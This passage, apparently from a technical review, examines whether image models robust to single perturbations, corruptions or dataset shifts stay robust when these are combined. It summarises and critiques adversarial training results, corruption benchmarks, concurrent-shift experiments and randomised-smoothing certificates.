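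Testers with less computing power have to leave out most orders. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) tests all 30 ordered pairs of six image corruptions, but only about 30 sequences of each length above two. In *TESTNAV* (2026), Arif, Hartung and colleagues apply four perturbation types in one fixed order, each at six severity levels including zero. This gives 1,296 combinations, whereas trying every order would give 18,321.

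### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To train on combinations, Hsiung and colleagues started from a noise-robust model. At each training step they applied all six perturbations in a random order, tuning the strengths to increase the error. The table compares the resulting models with ordinary and noise-robust ones of the same design (ResNet-50). The figures are percentages of pictures classified correctly. In the last two columns, the perturbations are applied in the learned order.

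| Dataset and training | Unmodified | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast | Noise | All five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 87.0 | 70.8 | 84.8 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 53.5 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, combinations | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 42.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
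| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, noise | 62.4 | 38.1 | 58.4 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 33.5 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, combinations | 60.0 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 25.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

The noise-robust CIFAR-10 model was at least 70% accurate under each semantic perturbation alone but 21.3% accurate under all five together. Separate failures on different pictures cannot account for the whole fall. Of the pictures the model had originally classified correctly, the five separate attacks made it misclassify 19.3%, 2.6%, 9.3%, 11.7% and 8.4%. These add up to 51.3%, so the model still classified at least 48.7% of those pictures correctly under every separate attack. It classified only 24.5% correctly under the combination, so at least 24.2% were emergent failures, meaning pictures it misclassified only when the attacks were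 combined. For the model trained on combinations, the same calculation gives a minimum of 4.5%.

The noise-robust models were also less accurate than the ordinary ones under the five semantic perturbations, at 21.3% compared with 44.2% on CIFAR-10 and 9.0% compared with 20.6% on ImageNet. Robustness to noise therefore did not indicate robustness to combined colour changes and rotation.

To make a similar point about public rankings, Hsiung and colleagues ranked ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by accuracy against noise and by accuracy against combined perturbations. The noise ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the combined ranking when the perturbations were applied in random orders and 0.38 when the orders were learned, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, the two combined rankings had a correlation of only 0.16 with each other. The combined test may rank these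 models unreliably, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the noise ranking is misleading.

### Robust to "any combination"?

According to the paper's abstract, models trained on combinations can be robust to "any combination" of the tested attacks. Six perturbation types form 57 combinations of two or more, ignoring order, and the paper reports results for five of these combinations on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. The results cover more than these counts suggest, because every perturbation's range includes no change. With a complete search, accuracy under any smaller combination would therefore be at least as high as under all six.

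The attack search does not find every perturbation that fools the model. For the ImageNet model trained on combinations, noise alone fooled the model on 57.9% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, but noise followed by rotation did so on only 56.5%. A complete search would have done at least as well with the combination, since it could have left the pictures unrotated. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the noise search ran for 20 steps when used alone and ten in combinations.

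Even with a complete search, the guaranteed minimum would be low. The models in the table kept only 18.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.8% on ImageNet under all six perturbations. Training on combinations made them much more robust than the alternatives, but most pictures still failed. Hsiung and colleagues also measured how ImageNet accuracy fell as they added perturbations:

| Perturbations included | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Combination-trained |
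|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 48.2 |
| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
| The above and brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| The above and contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| The above and noise | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

The combination-trained model lost 12.1 points when four semantic perturbations were added to hue, and another 27.1 when noise was added. It is substantially robust to semantic combinations, but much less robust to combinations that include noise.

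The training also reduced accuracy on unmodified pictures, by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on ImageNet compared with the noise-robust models. Accuracy against noise alone fell by 10.8 and 8.3 points, respectively. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* similarly reports that further training of a noise-robust model on a single semantic perturbation type usually reduced its robustness to noise.

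### How much tuning the training needs

Much of the benefit comes from training on combinations. Hsiung and colleagues applied semantic perturbations of random strength, in random order, to training pictures, then continued training a noise-robust model against noise on these pictures. This model used a different network design, WideResNet-34. Its accuracy rose from 8.1% to 47.5% under the five semantic perturbations, and from 1.5% to 9.8% under all six perturbations. Choosing the strengths to increase the model's error, instead of at random, raised these accuracies to 67.8% and 20.1%.

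Learning the order during training added little. It raised accuracy under all six perturbations from 20.1% to 21.9% but slightly lowered accuracy under the five semantic ones, from 67.8% to 66.7%. It also increased this design's training time from about 28 to 55 hours on eight graphics processors. These results support tuning the strengths much more than learning the order, although Hsiung and colleagues call order scheduling essential for training a robust model.

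### Later attacks and defences

The original attack applies each perturbation type once. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker repeat types and divide the allowed range between the repeats. For example, two rotations of up to 5° replace one of up to 10°. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, this raised the attack success rate from 35.5% to 49.1%. On ImageNet, repeating rotation and saturation in a three-perturbation sequence, for five in total, raised the rate from 23.8% to 35.5%. Repeats allow more orders and give the attacker more tuning steps, so the original attack probably missed many failures and its accuracy figures are likely too high.

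Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Fine-Tuning Adversarial Training*, confirmed the main pattern with stronger noise-robust models. They used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and *CARBEN*, a benchmark that Hsiung's group released with a public leaderboard. A model trained against noise with extra images from an image generator had 71.0% accuracy under noise, 53.5% under hue, saturation and noise, and 7.0% under all six perturbations. Years of progress against noise had barely improved robustness to all six together.

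Their own method trains two copies of a noise-robust model, one on noise and one on combined perturbations, and repeatedly averages their parameters. The larger model classified 93.6% of unmodified pictures correctly, 68.1% under noise and 23.7% under all six perturbations. It largely avoided the loss of ordinary accuracy and noise robustness that Hsiung and colleagues had seen. But the best earlier model trained on combined perturbations scored 22.2% under all six in the same test, and a difference of 1.5 points on 1,000 pictures could easily be chance. The gain was clearer between networks of the same design, where the new method scored 23.0% and the earlier one 15.2%, although the new method also used generated training pictures.

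### Perturbation types left out of training

Hsiung and colleagues tested their combination-trained models only on perturbation types used in training, so their results do not show how these models would handle fog, blur or warping, alone or added to the six. An earlier workshop version, *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, included the question of whether the training would also help against "unseen threat models". The question in the later paper is about composite perturbations instead.

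Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that existing defences gave little robustness to attack types absent from training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths, and every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. These tests applied one type at a time, so the models did poorly on the union of perturbation types even without combining them.

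Some training methods also improve robustness to perturbation types not used in training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* adds a penalty for how far an attack moves the model's output scores. A model trained this way against noise of limited Euclidean length also became more robust to small, unseen spatial distortions. The paper proves that the difference in average error between two attacks is bounded by the distances they can move the scores, up to a constant factor and a sampling term. One could apply the same bound to a combination by treating it as a single attack, but this would require measuring how far the combination moves the scores, not just how far each perturbation does.

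## Blur, noise and other image corruptions in combination

Images also get damaged without an attacker. A moving camera blurs the scene, a dim room makes the sensor noisy, and compression removes fine detail. Researchers call these changes corruptions. Corruption tests usually measure average accuracy at chosen strengths, whereas the attacks on colour and rotation tune each change to the model's weaknesses. Corruptions often have related causes, so they tend to occur together. A photograph taken at night from a moving car is likely to be dark, noisy and blurred.

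### A score built from separate tests

The usual way of reporting corruption robustness comes from the ImageNet-C benchmark, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. It applies 15 corruption types to ImageNet test images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital changes such as compression. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set, each with only one type of corruption.

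To score a network on one corruption type, testers add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. The average measures how well a network handles a typical single corruption but, like other rates measured separately, doesn't show how many pictures the network classifies correctly in every test.

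Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that snow, blur, pixelation "and novel combinations of these" do not confuse people. They wanted machines to match this ability, but their benchmark left out combinations. Later benchmarks have mostly tested corruptions separately too. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies 19 corruption types one at a time at five severities, and *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) reports separate accuracy changes for 12 corruptions of video.

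Good scores on these tests may not extend even to other single corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on 512 different sets of image changes. For 12 of 15 test corruptions, error was clearly lower when some of the training changes looked similar to the corruption. For example, a picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks like one with motion blur, and training on such pictures improved accuracy under that corruption. When they tested on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in the benchmark, the gains from leading training methods shrank considerably. A picture that is both blurred and swirled may look unlike any picture with only one of these changes, so the same problem could arise with combinations.

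### Training on one corruption, testing on several

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues tested whether robustness to single corruptions extends to combinations. They used six corruptions, each at a fixed strength: a contrast change, blur, impulse noise (randomly placed bright or dark pixels), colour inversion, a 90° rotation and a swirl. They trained networks on clean pictures and pictures with one corruption, then tested them on pictures with two to six corruptions, in 160 different sequences. The datasets were EMNIST (47 classes of handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and FaceScrub (photographs of 388 people).

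They compared three methods. Ordinary training shows the network all seven kinds of picture and penalises wrong answers.

Contrastive training adds a penalty based on the network's representation of each picture, which is the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a class. The penalty falls when differently corrupted versions of the same picture have similar representations, and when different pictures have dissimilar ones. Researchers hope that a network that represents a blurred cat and a rotated cat alike will also recognise a cat that is both blurred and rotated.

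The modular method first trains a network on clean pictures and then freezes it. For each corruption, it trains extra layers, called a module, to turn the network's internal representation of a corrupted picture into that of the clean one. For a picture with inverted colours and blur, Mason and colleagues insert both modules. This requires telling the system which corruptions are present, whereas the other two methods receive only the picture. The modular results therefore do not show how the network would perform on an ordinary damaged photograph without that information.

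On single corruptions, all three methods came close to the ceiling, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean pictures. With two corruptions, ordinary and contrastive training were still far above chance, but neither reached the ceiling for any pair. Both remained fairly accurate with three, but with five or six they rarely beat random guessing, which is right about 2% of the time on EMNIST, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on FaceScrub. Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training. The modular method had the highest average accuracy in every group except pairs of corruptions on FaceScrub, where contrastive training was marginally ahead.

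These results come from the training run that Mason and colleagues selected as the most instructive of three. In another run, the modular method did better with five corruptions on CIFAR-10 but much worse on FaceScrub. The main reason was where the modules sat in the network. Mason and colleagues tried each position briefly and kept the one with the best accuracy on single corruptions. But position could greatly affect accuracy on combinations while barely changing accuracy on single corruptions, so the single-corruption tests were a poor guide to where to place the modules.

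Repairing the image itself has similar difficulties. Mason and colleagues also trained a network to remove each corruption and ran the relevant networks in sequence. This did relatively poorly with two or three corruptions, largely because the order of the repairs mattered, but often beat every other method on longer sequences. A repair can also do damage when its corruption is absent. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a noise-removal step raised ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because it slightly blurred images that had no noise. *Restore-R1* (2025) trains an agent to restore images with several corruptions at once, such as rain, darkness and noise. The restored images looked at least as good as those from supervised methods, but this doesn't show that they are easier to classify.

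### Similar representations did not predict accuracy

An auditor who can't test every combination might instead examine the network's internal representations. If a network represents clean, blurred and rotated pictures similarly, it seems to have learned to ignore blur and rotation. Mason and colleagues tested whether this similarity, called invariance, predicts accuracy on combined corruptions.

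They calculated two scores for each neuron in the network's second-to-last layer. Take the class that activates the neuron most. Let aᵢ be its average activation for that class on clean pictures or under one of the single corruptions in the combination, and let a꜀ be its activation under the whole combination, all rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The scores are

single-corruption invariance = 1 − (largest aᵢ − smallest aᵢ)

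combination invariance = 1 − (smallest difference between a꜀ and any aᵢ).

In the paper's worked example, a neuron has an activation of 1.000 on clean pictures, 0.998 after a contrast change and 0.955 after blur. Its single-corruption invariance is 0.955, which looks reassuring. With both corruptions, the activation drops to 0.638. This is 0.317 below the nearest single-corruption activation, so the combination invariance is only 0.683.

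On EMNIST, median single-corruption invariance had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations of corruptions. Combination invariance correlated strongly with that accuracy, but single-corruption invariance predicted combination invariance poorly, and the two were sometimes negatively correlated. The other datasets mostly showed the same pattern. On some combinations, the modular network was more accurate than the other methods were on any combination, despite its lower single-corruption invariance.

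Like separate accuracy tests, the measurement doesn't cover how blur changes a picture that is already rotated. Measuring combination invariance would cover this, but it requires running the network on pictures with the combined changes, and an auditor who does that can count the errors directly.

Single-corruption invariance generally did not correlate with accuracy on combinations, except for ordinary training on CIFAR-10. This is limited evidence against invariance as a training goal, because the correlations compare different combinations within each training method and so don't show whether more invariant networks are more robust overall. Contrastive training also raised invariance only slightly. Mason and colleagues suggest that this may be because they chose its settings using accuracy on single corruptions, which a heavy contrastive penalty reduced.

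### Would people recognise these pictures?

A picture with six corruptions may be unrecognisable to anyone. Even a single corruption often hides the object at the highest ImageNet-C severity, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that severity out. Some changes can also alter the correct answer, as when an N turned by 90° looks like a Z. Mason and colleagues report no test with people, so the near-chance results with five or six corruptions are weak evidence about robustness.

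The results for pairs are harder to attribute to lost information. Inverting the colours and rotating the picture by 90° loses none, because reversing both changes restores the original exactly. Networks given ordinary or contrastive training still fell short of the ceiling on such pairs, although they had trained on each change separately. Some information also remains after the longer sequences, since the image-repair networks often classified those pictures more accurately than the other methods.

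Information that a computer can recover may be useless to a human viewer, so evaluating the objection requires human data. Most available data concern single corruptions. Dodge and Karam found in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) that people classified blurred and noisy pictures more accurately than the networks of the time. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), networks trained on at least 14 million images had come close to human robustness by 2021, except under blur.

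People can also do badly under a single severe corruption. In *SpaceDG*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people about distances, directions and objects in indoor scenes. One group scored 80.4% on clean pictures, and another 59.5% on pictures with one of nine corruptions. The researchers did not test people on combined corruptions. Such a test could follow the design of *LAION-C* (2025), in which 19 people saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 classes. Repeating this with pairs and triples of corruptions would show at what point a model's errors stop counting as robustness failures.

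### Realistic mixtures

Zhou and colleagues tested models on six mixtures of corruptions that imitate real situations, such as taking a picture at night or through a wet lens. Each mixture has one main corruption at full strength and one or two milder ones. The table compares each model's score on a mixture with its lowest score on any one of those corruptions alone at full strength. The base model is Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about pictures. The trained model is Qwen3-VL-8B after further training on questions about pictures with one corruption each.

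| Mixture | Base, worst part alone | Base, mixture | Trained, worst part alone | Trained, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light, motion blur, low resolution | 36.1 | 31.5 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Haze, low resolution, motion blur | 40.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Water droplets, motion blur, low light | 36.1 | 32.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 |
| Over-exposure, motion blur | 40.1 | 44.7 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| Motion blur, defocus, low resolution | 38.4 | 39.8 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
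| Defocus, compression | 38.4 | 37.4 | 65.6 | 63.8 |

Both models scored lower on each of the two mixtures with low light than on the hardest single corruption in that mixture. The base model did no better on these mixtures than the 33.5 it scored without a picture, so the corrupted pictures did not help it. The trained model scored over 55 on the same mixtures, which suggests that the pictures still contained useful information, although some of its advantage may come from having learned typical answers to such questions.

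The trained model did slightly better on three mixtures than on the worst single corruption in each. The corruptions did not necessarily cancel out, because the one that was most harmful alone may have been among the milder ones in the mixture. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for models that process several kinds of input. Even when a mixture is harder than its worst corruption alone, there may be no emergent failures, meaning wrong answers to questions the model got right under each corruption separately. The base model's scores under single corruptions are so low that it may not have answered any question correctly under all of them.

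In another experiment, combining corruptions did little harm beyond their separate effects. In *CLEAR*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Bagel to reconstruct missing visual detail before answering a question. Each training picture had one corruption. The trained model scored 70.3 on clean pictures, 68.4 with one medium-strength corruption and 65.8 with three. If each corruption had lowered the score by the same 1.9 points, three would have reduced it to 64.6, somewhat below the actual score.

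The original Bagel scored 59.4 with one corruption and 63.2 with three. It also scored slightly higher with a single high-strength corruption than with a single medium-strength one. Hao and colleagues suggest that moderate damage leaves misleading details, while severe damage makes the model rely more on the overall scene and the wording of the question. However, more than half of the gain from one corruption to three comes from MMBench, one of the six question sets, where Bagel scored 59.3 with one medium-strength corruption and 67.9 with one high-strength corruption. The 59.3 is unusually low, so the gain is weak evidence that combining corruptions helps.

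Combined corruptions can also do little more harm than one alone when each is enough to cause failure. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) estimated how much correcting a robot-control model's camera images would reduce its risk of failure. When both the lighting and the viewpoint had changed, correcting the lighting alone reduced the risk by 0.04, correcting the viewpoint alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. In a second model, the effects of different corruptions mostly added up, so the pattern depends on the model as well as on the corruptions.

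### Rain, darkness and blocked cameras in driving

Tests of object detectors for driving often treat weather and darkness as separate conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares clear weather, fog, rain and night, and finds detection least stable at night. Results for these separate categories do not show how a detector would perform on a rainy night.

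*Hidden Hazards* (2026) combines real conditions with an artificial one by blocking part of the camera image in rain and night recordings of hazards in a car's path. In 1,040 night scenes, a driving model called AutoVLA travelled 2.75 metres further when the blocked area covered the hazard than when it was elsewhere, and its collision rate was 4.4 percentage points higher. For a second model, Qwen-Drive, the collision rate rose by 9.0 points. The increases in rain were not statistically significant, but there were only 186 rain scenes.

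Real night recordings differ from daytime ones in traffic and surroundings as well as brightness. In simulation, a tester can vary the image alone. *RobustCLEVR* (2024) uses a causal model to set the strength of each corruption, either independently or based on the strength of another. A tester could use this approach to make noise increase as the light fades, as it does in a real camera, and so focus on combinations that are likely to occur.

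## Several dataset shifts at once

A model can fail on unaltered pictures if they differ from its training pictures. Researchers call such a difference between training and test data a distribution shift, and shifts often occur together. For example, a model that identifies animals in camera-trap photographs may have few training pictures of rare species and none from the places where people will use it. Researchers can test shifts one at a time or in combination, as they do with perturbations.

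The largest experiment on combined shifts also gives the strongest evidence that results for single shifts help predict results for combinations. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data from eight datasets. The methods include network designs, ways of altering training images, techniques for countering particular shifts, and ready-made models such as GPT-4o.

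### Three shifts in a set of coloured shapes

One of the datasets, dSprites, contains pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, and the model has to name the shape. Each object is red, yellow or blue, has an orange, green or purple background, and comes in one of three sizes. In the test pictures, all 81 combinations of shape, colours and size are equally common. Jeon and colleagues changed the training pictures to create three kinds of shift defined in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021).

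| Shift | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | 99% show a red square, a yellow ellipse or a blue heart | every shape is equally common in every colour |
| Under-represented values | few objects are red | a third of the objects are red |
| Unseen values | no objects are blue | a third of the objects are blue |

The researchers combined shifts by applying each one to a different attribute. For example, the object's colour might match its shape in nearly every training picture, while purple backgrounds are missing and large objects are rare. With three attributes, there are nine ways to create a single shift, 18 to combine two and six to combine all three. Applying these 33 settings to each of five datasets gives 165 pairs of training and test data. The other three pairs come from camera traps, satellite images and tissue slides from different hospitals,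 where several shifts occur naturally and the researchers did not control them.

The experiment did not combine two shifts of the same kind, such as an object colour and a background colour that both match the shape.

### Accuracy under one, two and three shifts

Average accuracy fell as the number of shifts rose. Among single shifts, the misleading correlation lowered accuracy the most, followed by unseen values and then under-represented values. Unseen and under-represented values together lowered accuracy more than either did alone, but less than the misleading correlation did by itself. Adding other shifts to a misleading correlation hardly lowered accuracy further.

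Accuracy falls as the number of shifts increases partly because the misleading correlation is present more often. It occurs in a third of the single-shift settings, two thirds of the pairs and all of the triples. If accuracy were 50% whenever the correlation was present and 80% otherwise, average accuracy would be 70% for one shift, 60% for two and 50% for three, even though no combination would be harder than its worst shift alone. The pair without a misleading correlation gives better evidence that combining shifts does extra harm, because accuracy there was lower than under either shift alone.

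The comparison by number of shifts relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, because a fair comparison needs training sets of similar size and the other datasets often had too few suitable pictures. In Shapes3D, another set of coloured shapes, the training set has 65 pictures when the shift is a misleading correlation and 624 when it is under-represented values, so any difference in accuracy could come from the amount of training data.

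*SIMSHIFT* (2025) also found combined shifts harder in a very different task, using neural networks to predict the results of physical simulations. In simulations of hot rolling metal slabs, the gap between training and test error was larger when both the slab's temperature and the reduction in its thickness changed than when only the reduction changed. This happened with every network design tested.

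### Why the misleading correlation dominates

A likely explanation is that when colour matches shape in 99% of the training pictures, a network can reach 99% accuracy by using colour alone. Only about 11 of the 1,091 dSprites training pictures break the correlation, and only about two of 227 in CelebA. Jeon and colleagues also chose each method's settings using validation pictures with the same correlation, so a network that relied on colour would have scored very well on them.

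Colour is unrelated to shape in the test pictures, so such a network is right a third of the time, the same as guessing. Leaving purple backgrounds out of its training data can hardly lower its accuracy further, because it uses neither the background nor the shape.

The same reasoning applies to a network that relies on colour only some of the time. Suppose it uses colour for 80% of the test pictures and gets a third of them right, and uses shape for the other 20% and gets them all right. Its accuracy is 46.7%. If a second shift then spoils one in ten of the answers based on shape, accuracy falls by only two points, whereas a network that always used shape would lose ten points.

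An auditor therefore cannot conclude that the model is robust to the second shift just because accuracy is nearly the same with and without it. If developers remove the misleading correlation, the network may start to use shape, and the second shift will then reduce accuracy more.

One of the experiment's visualisations fits this explanation. Jeon and colleagues plotted the internal representations of CelebA pictures in a network trained with all three shifts. In the worst-performing network, the representations depended on hair colour, which had the misleading correlation, but not on smiling or hair style, which had the other two shifts.

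The ordering of the three shifts in the coloured-shapes experiment may depend on the choice of a 99% correlation, and a weaker one might not dominate. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested methods that discourage networks from relying on misleading features. The methods generally helped little when the correlation in the training data was moderate, and more when it was 95% or 98%, which suggests that networks rely more on a misleading feature when the correlation is stronger. Differences between the methods appeared at weaker correlations in chest X-rays, where the patient's sex was the misleading feature, than in artificial examples.

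### Do methods that help with one shift help with others?

Jeon and colleagues found that a method that improves accuracy under one shift tends to improve it under the others, even if it was designed for only one. The best examples are standard ways of altering training pictures, such as random crops and colour changes. Averaged over all shifts and the five controlled datasets, four such methods reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary network (ResNet-18). PnD, which is designed to counter misleading correlations, reached 68.2%, and L2D, which is designed for unseen values, reached 66.4%.

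Some of this consistency probably reflects better learning in general. The altered training pictures also raised accuracy when there was no shift, and the training sets were small enough for any extra variety to help. Pretraining on ImageNet raised every method's average too. Many of the specialised methods barely helped or lowered accuracy. Two methods for improving accuracy on the worst-performing group averaged 61.6%, slightly below the ordinary network.

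Earlier studies had found less consistency. According to *OoD-Bench* (2021), most methods do not do equally well on datasets with misleading correlations and datasets with new kinds of input. For *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and measured each model's accuracy on the group of inputs where it did worst. Existing methods helped with misleading correlations and rare classes, but helped little with under-represented attributes and not at all with unseen ones.

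One of these methods, DFR, retrains only the last part of a network on balanced data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, a dataset with a misleading correlation, but lowered it from 27.7% to 26.3% on Living17, where the test pictures come from subgroups absent from training. Retraining the last part can make a network use the right features if it has already learned them, but cannot add new ones.

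The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the datasets and methods differed. Yang and colleagues sorted existing datasets by their main type of shift, so the datasets also differed in many other ways, whereas Jeon and colleagues created every shift within the same datasets. Altering the training pictures worked best for Jeon and colleagues, but Yang and colleagues list only one method of this kind.

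In language models, fixing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write answers that score highly on a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. Reward models often give long answers higher scores, so the researchers penalised length. The answers became shorter, but the language model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

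Their explanation is that length and confidence tend to occur together and can both raise the reward. Penalising length leaves confidence as a way to score highly, so training pushes the model towards it. They prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a fix removed the bias or shifted it elsewhere, even if the scores use people's true preferences. Checking the newly trained model's own answers for several biases can show this. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias.

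### Ranking methods and predicting accuracy

Even if the same methods help with every shift, their scores under single shifts may not predict their accuracy under a combination. For example, if one method scores 80% under each shift alone and another scores 70%, they might score 75% and 65% under the combination, or 20% and 10%. The single-shift scores rank the methods correctly in both cases, which is enough for a developer choosing between them, but an auditor who needs to know whether accuracy will stay above 60% has to test the combination.

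Jeon and colleagues' finding supports using single-shift scores for ranking, but it does not provide a way to calculate accuracy under a combination of shifts. In their experiment, the lowest single-shift score would be a fairly good estimate of that accuracy when one of the shifts is a misleading correlation, but it would be too high when unseen and under-represented values are combined.

Rankings and averages do not show what happens to a particular input. Jeon and colleagues trained a new network for every combination of shifts, so the scores under single and combined shifts belong to different networks. Because two networks with the same average can fail on different pictures, the experiment cannot show how many failures are emergent. Its results describe training methods, whereas a safety audit usually concerns one finished model.

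### How well do the rankings hold up?

Jeon and colleagues describe the consistency between shifts in general terms and do not report how closely the single-shift and combined-shift rankings agree. Their averages allow a related comparison between the five controlled datasets and the three real-world collections. For the 20 trained methods in their main results, the rank correlation between the two averages is 0.29 without ImageNet pre-training and 0.54 with it. The controlled averages include combined shifts as well as single ones, so single-shift scores alone could agree more or less closely with the real-world averages.

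The best methods on the controlled datasets lost their lead on real-world data when trained from scratch. The four methods that alter training pictures averaged 51.2%, below the ordinary ResNet-18 at 53.9%. With pre-training they averaged 68.3%, compared with 61.6% for ResNet-18 and 67.8% for ResNet-50, a larger ordinary network. The paper names ResNet-18 as the basis for all the methods, but on the camera-trap data these four used exactly as much memory as ResNet-50. If they were built on ResNet-50, altering the pictures added only about half a point with pre-training.

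Accuracy can fall sharply when the subject matter changes too. Ready-made models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets, close to the pre-trained ResNet-18's 81.5%, but only 32.2% on the real-world collections, where ResNet-18 scored 61.6%. Much of this gap probably came from unfamiliar content, since one of the ready-made models, LLaVA-1.5, rose from 4.6% to 91.1% after further training on the camera-trap pictures.

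Rankings can also differ from one single-axis test to another. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) ranked image classifiers by how closely their mistakes matched people's, separately for 17 types of image distortion. Some pairs of distortions gave similar rankings, but others did not. Two of Rowe and colleagues' networks had nearly equal scores on every separate test but very different accuracy under a combination.

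Tang and Bharati (*PREEMPT*, 2026) tested more directly whether results for one change predict results for several. They studied four methods that add a faint pattern to a picture to disrupt attempts to edit it with AI. For each method, they compared results after a single edit to the picture's content or style with results over a sequence of four edits. The single-edit scores explained only about 16% of the variation in the four-edit results, and the ranking of the methods often changed.

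This is weaker evidence against single-change rankings than it first appears. The calculation uses the same single-edit score for a method in every kind of sequence, so that score cannot explain differences between kinds of sequence. Three of the four methods also had almost equal single-edit scores (0.453, 0.459 and 0.469), so small differences could easily reverse their order. These scores measure how similar the edited picture is to the original. The paper treats low similarity as successful protection after one edit but as lost protection over a sequence, which makes it hard to tell which method holds up best.

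The first content or style edit often had the largest effect. In sequences of only such edits, it accounted for 63% to 93% of the total change in score, depending on the method. In mixed sequences that began with a simple operation such as blurring or compression, the score hardly changed until the first content or style edit. Testing that edit alone would therefore capture much of the change that testing blurring alone would miss.

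## Mathematical certificates for combined image transformations

Separate proofs of robustness to rotation and to brightness changes, like separate tests, do not cover an image that is both rotated and brightened. Covering that image requires either showing that the combined change falls within an existing certificate or proving a new certificate for the combination.

### Voting over noisy copies

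Most of the certificates discussed below use randomised smoothing. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this most common answer, not to the network's answer on a single picture.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Moving the picture by a Euclidean distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, a class that had a share p of the votes keeps a share of

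Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The class therefore keeps its majority at any distance below

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, r is 0.64.

The exact value of p is unknown, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a lower bound that typically has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sample size limits how large a change a certificate can cover. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 copies per picture. Even if all 100 agree, the lower bound is only 93.3%, so r cannot exceed 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 3.8σ.

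### When separate distances add up

Suppose a certificate covers every image within distance r of the original. One change moves the image by at most a, and a second change moves the result by at most b. The final image is then at most a + b from the original, so the certificate covers the combination if a + b is at most r.

For example, a certificate that reaches 0.64 covers a faint watermark of size 0.3 combined with sensor noise of size 0.3, because together they move the picture by at most 0.6. If each has size 0.4, the certificate covers either one alone, but together they could move the picture by 0.8. The classifier may still be right, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. If the watermark and the noise are known to affect different pixels, the total distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, which is within range.

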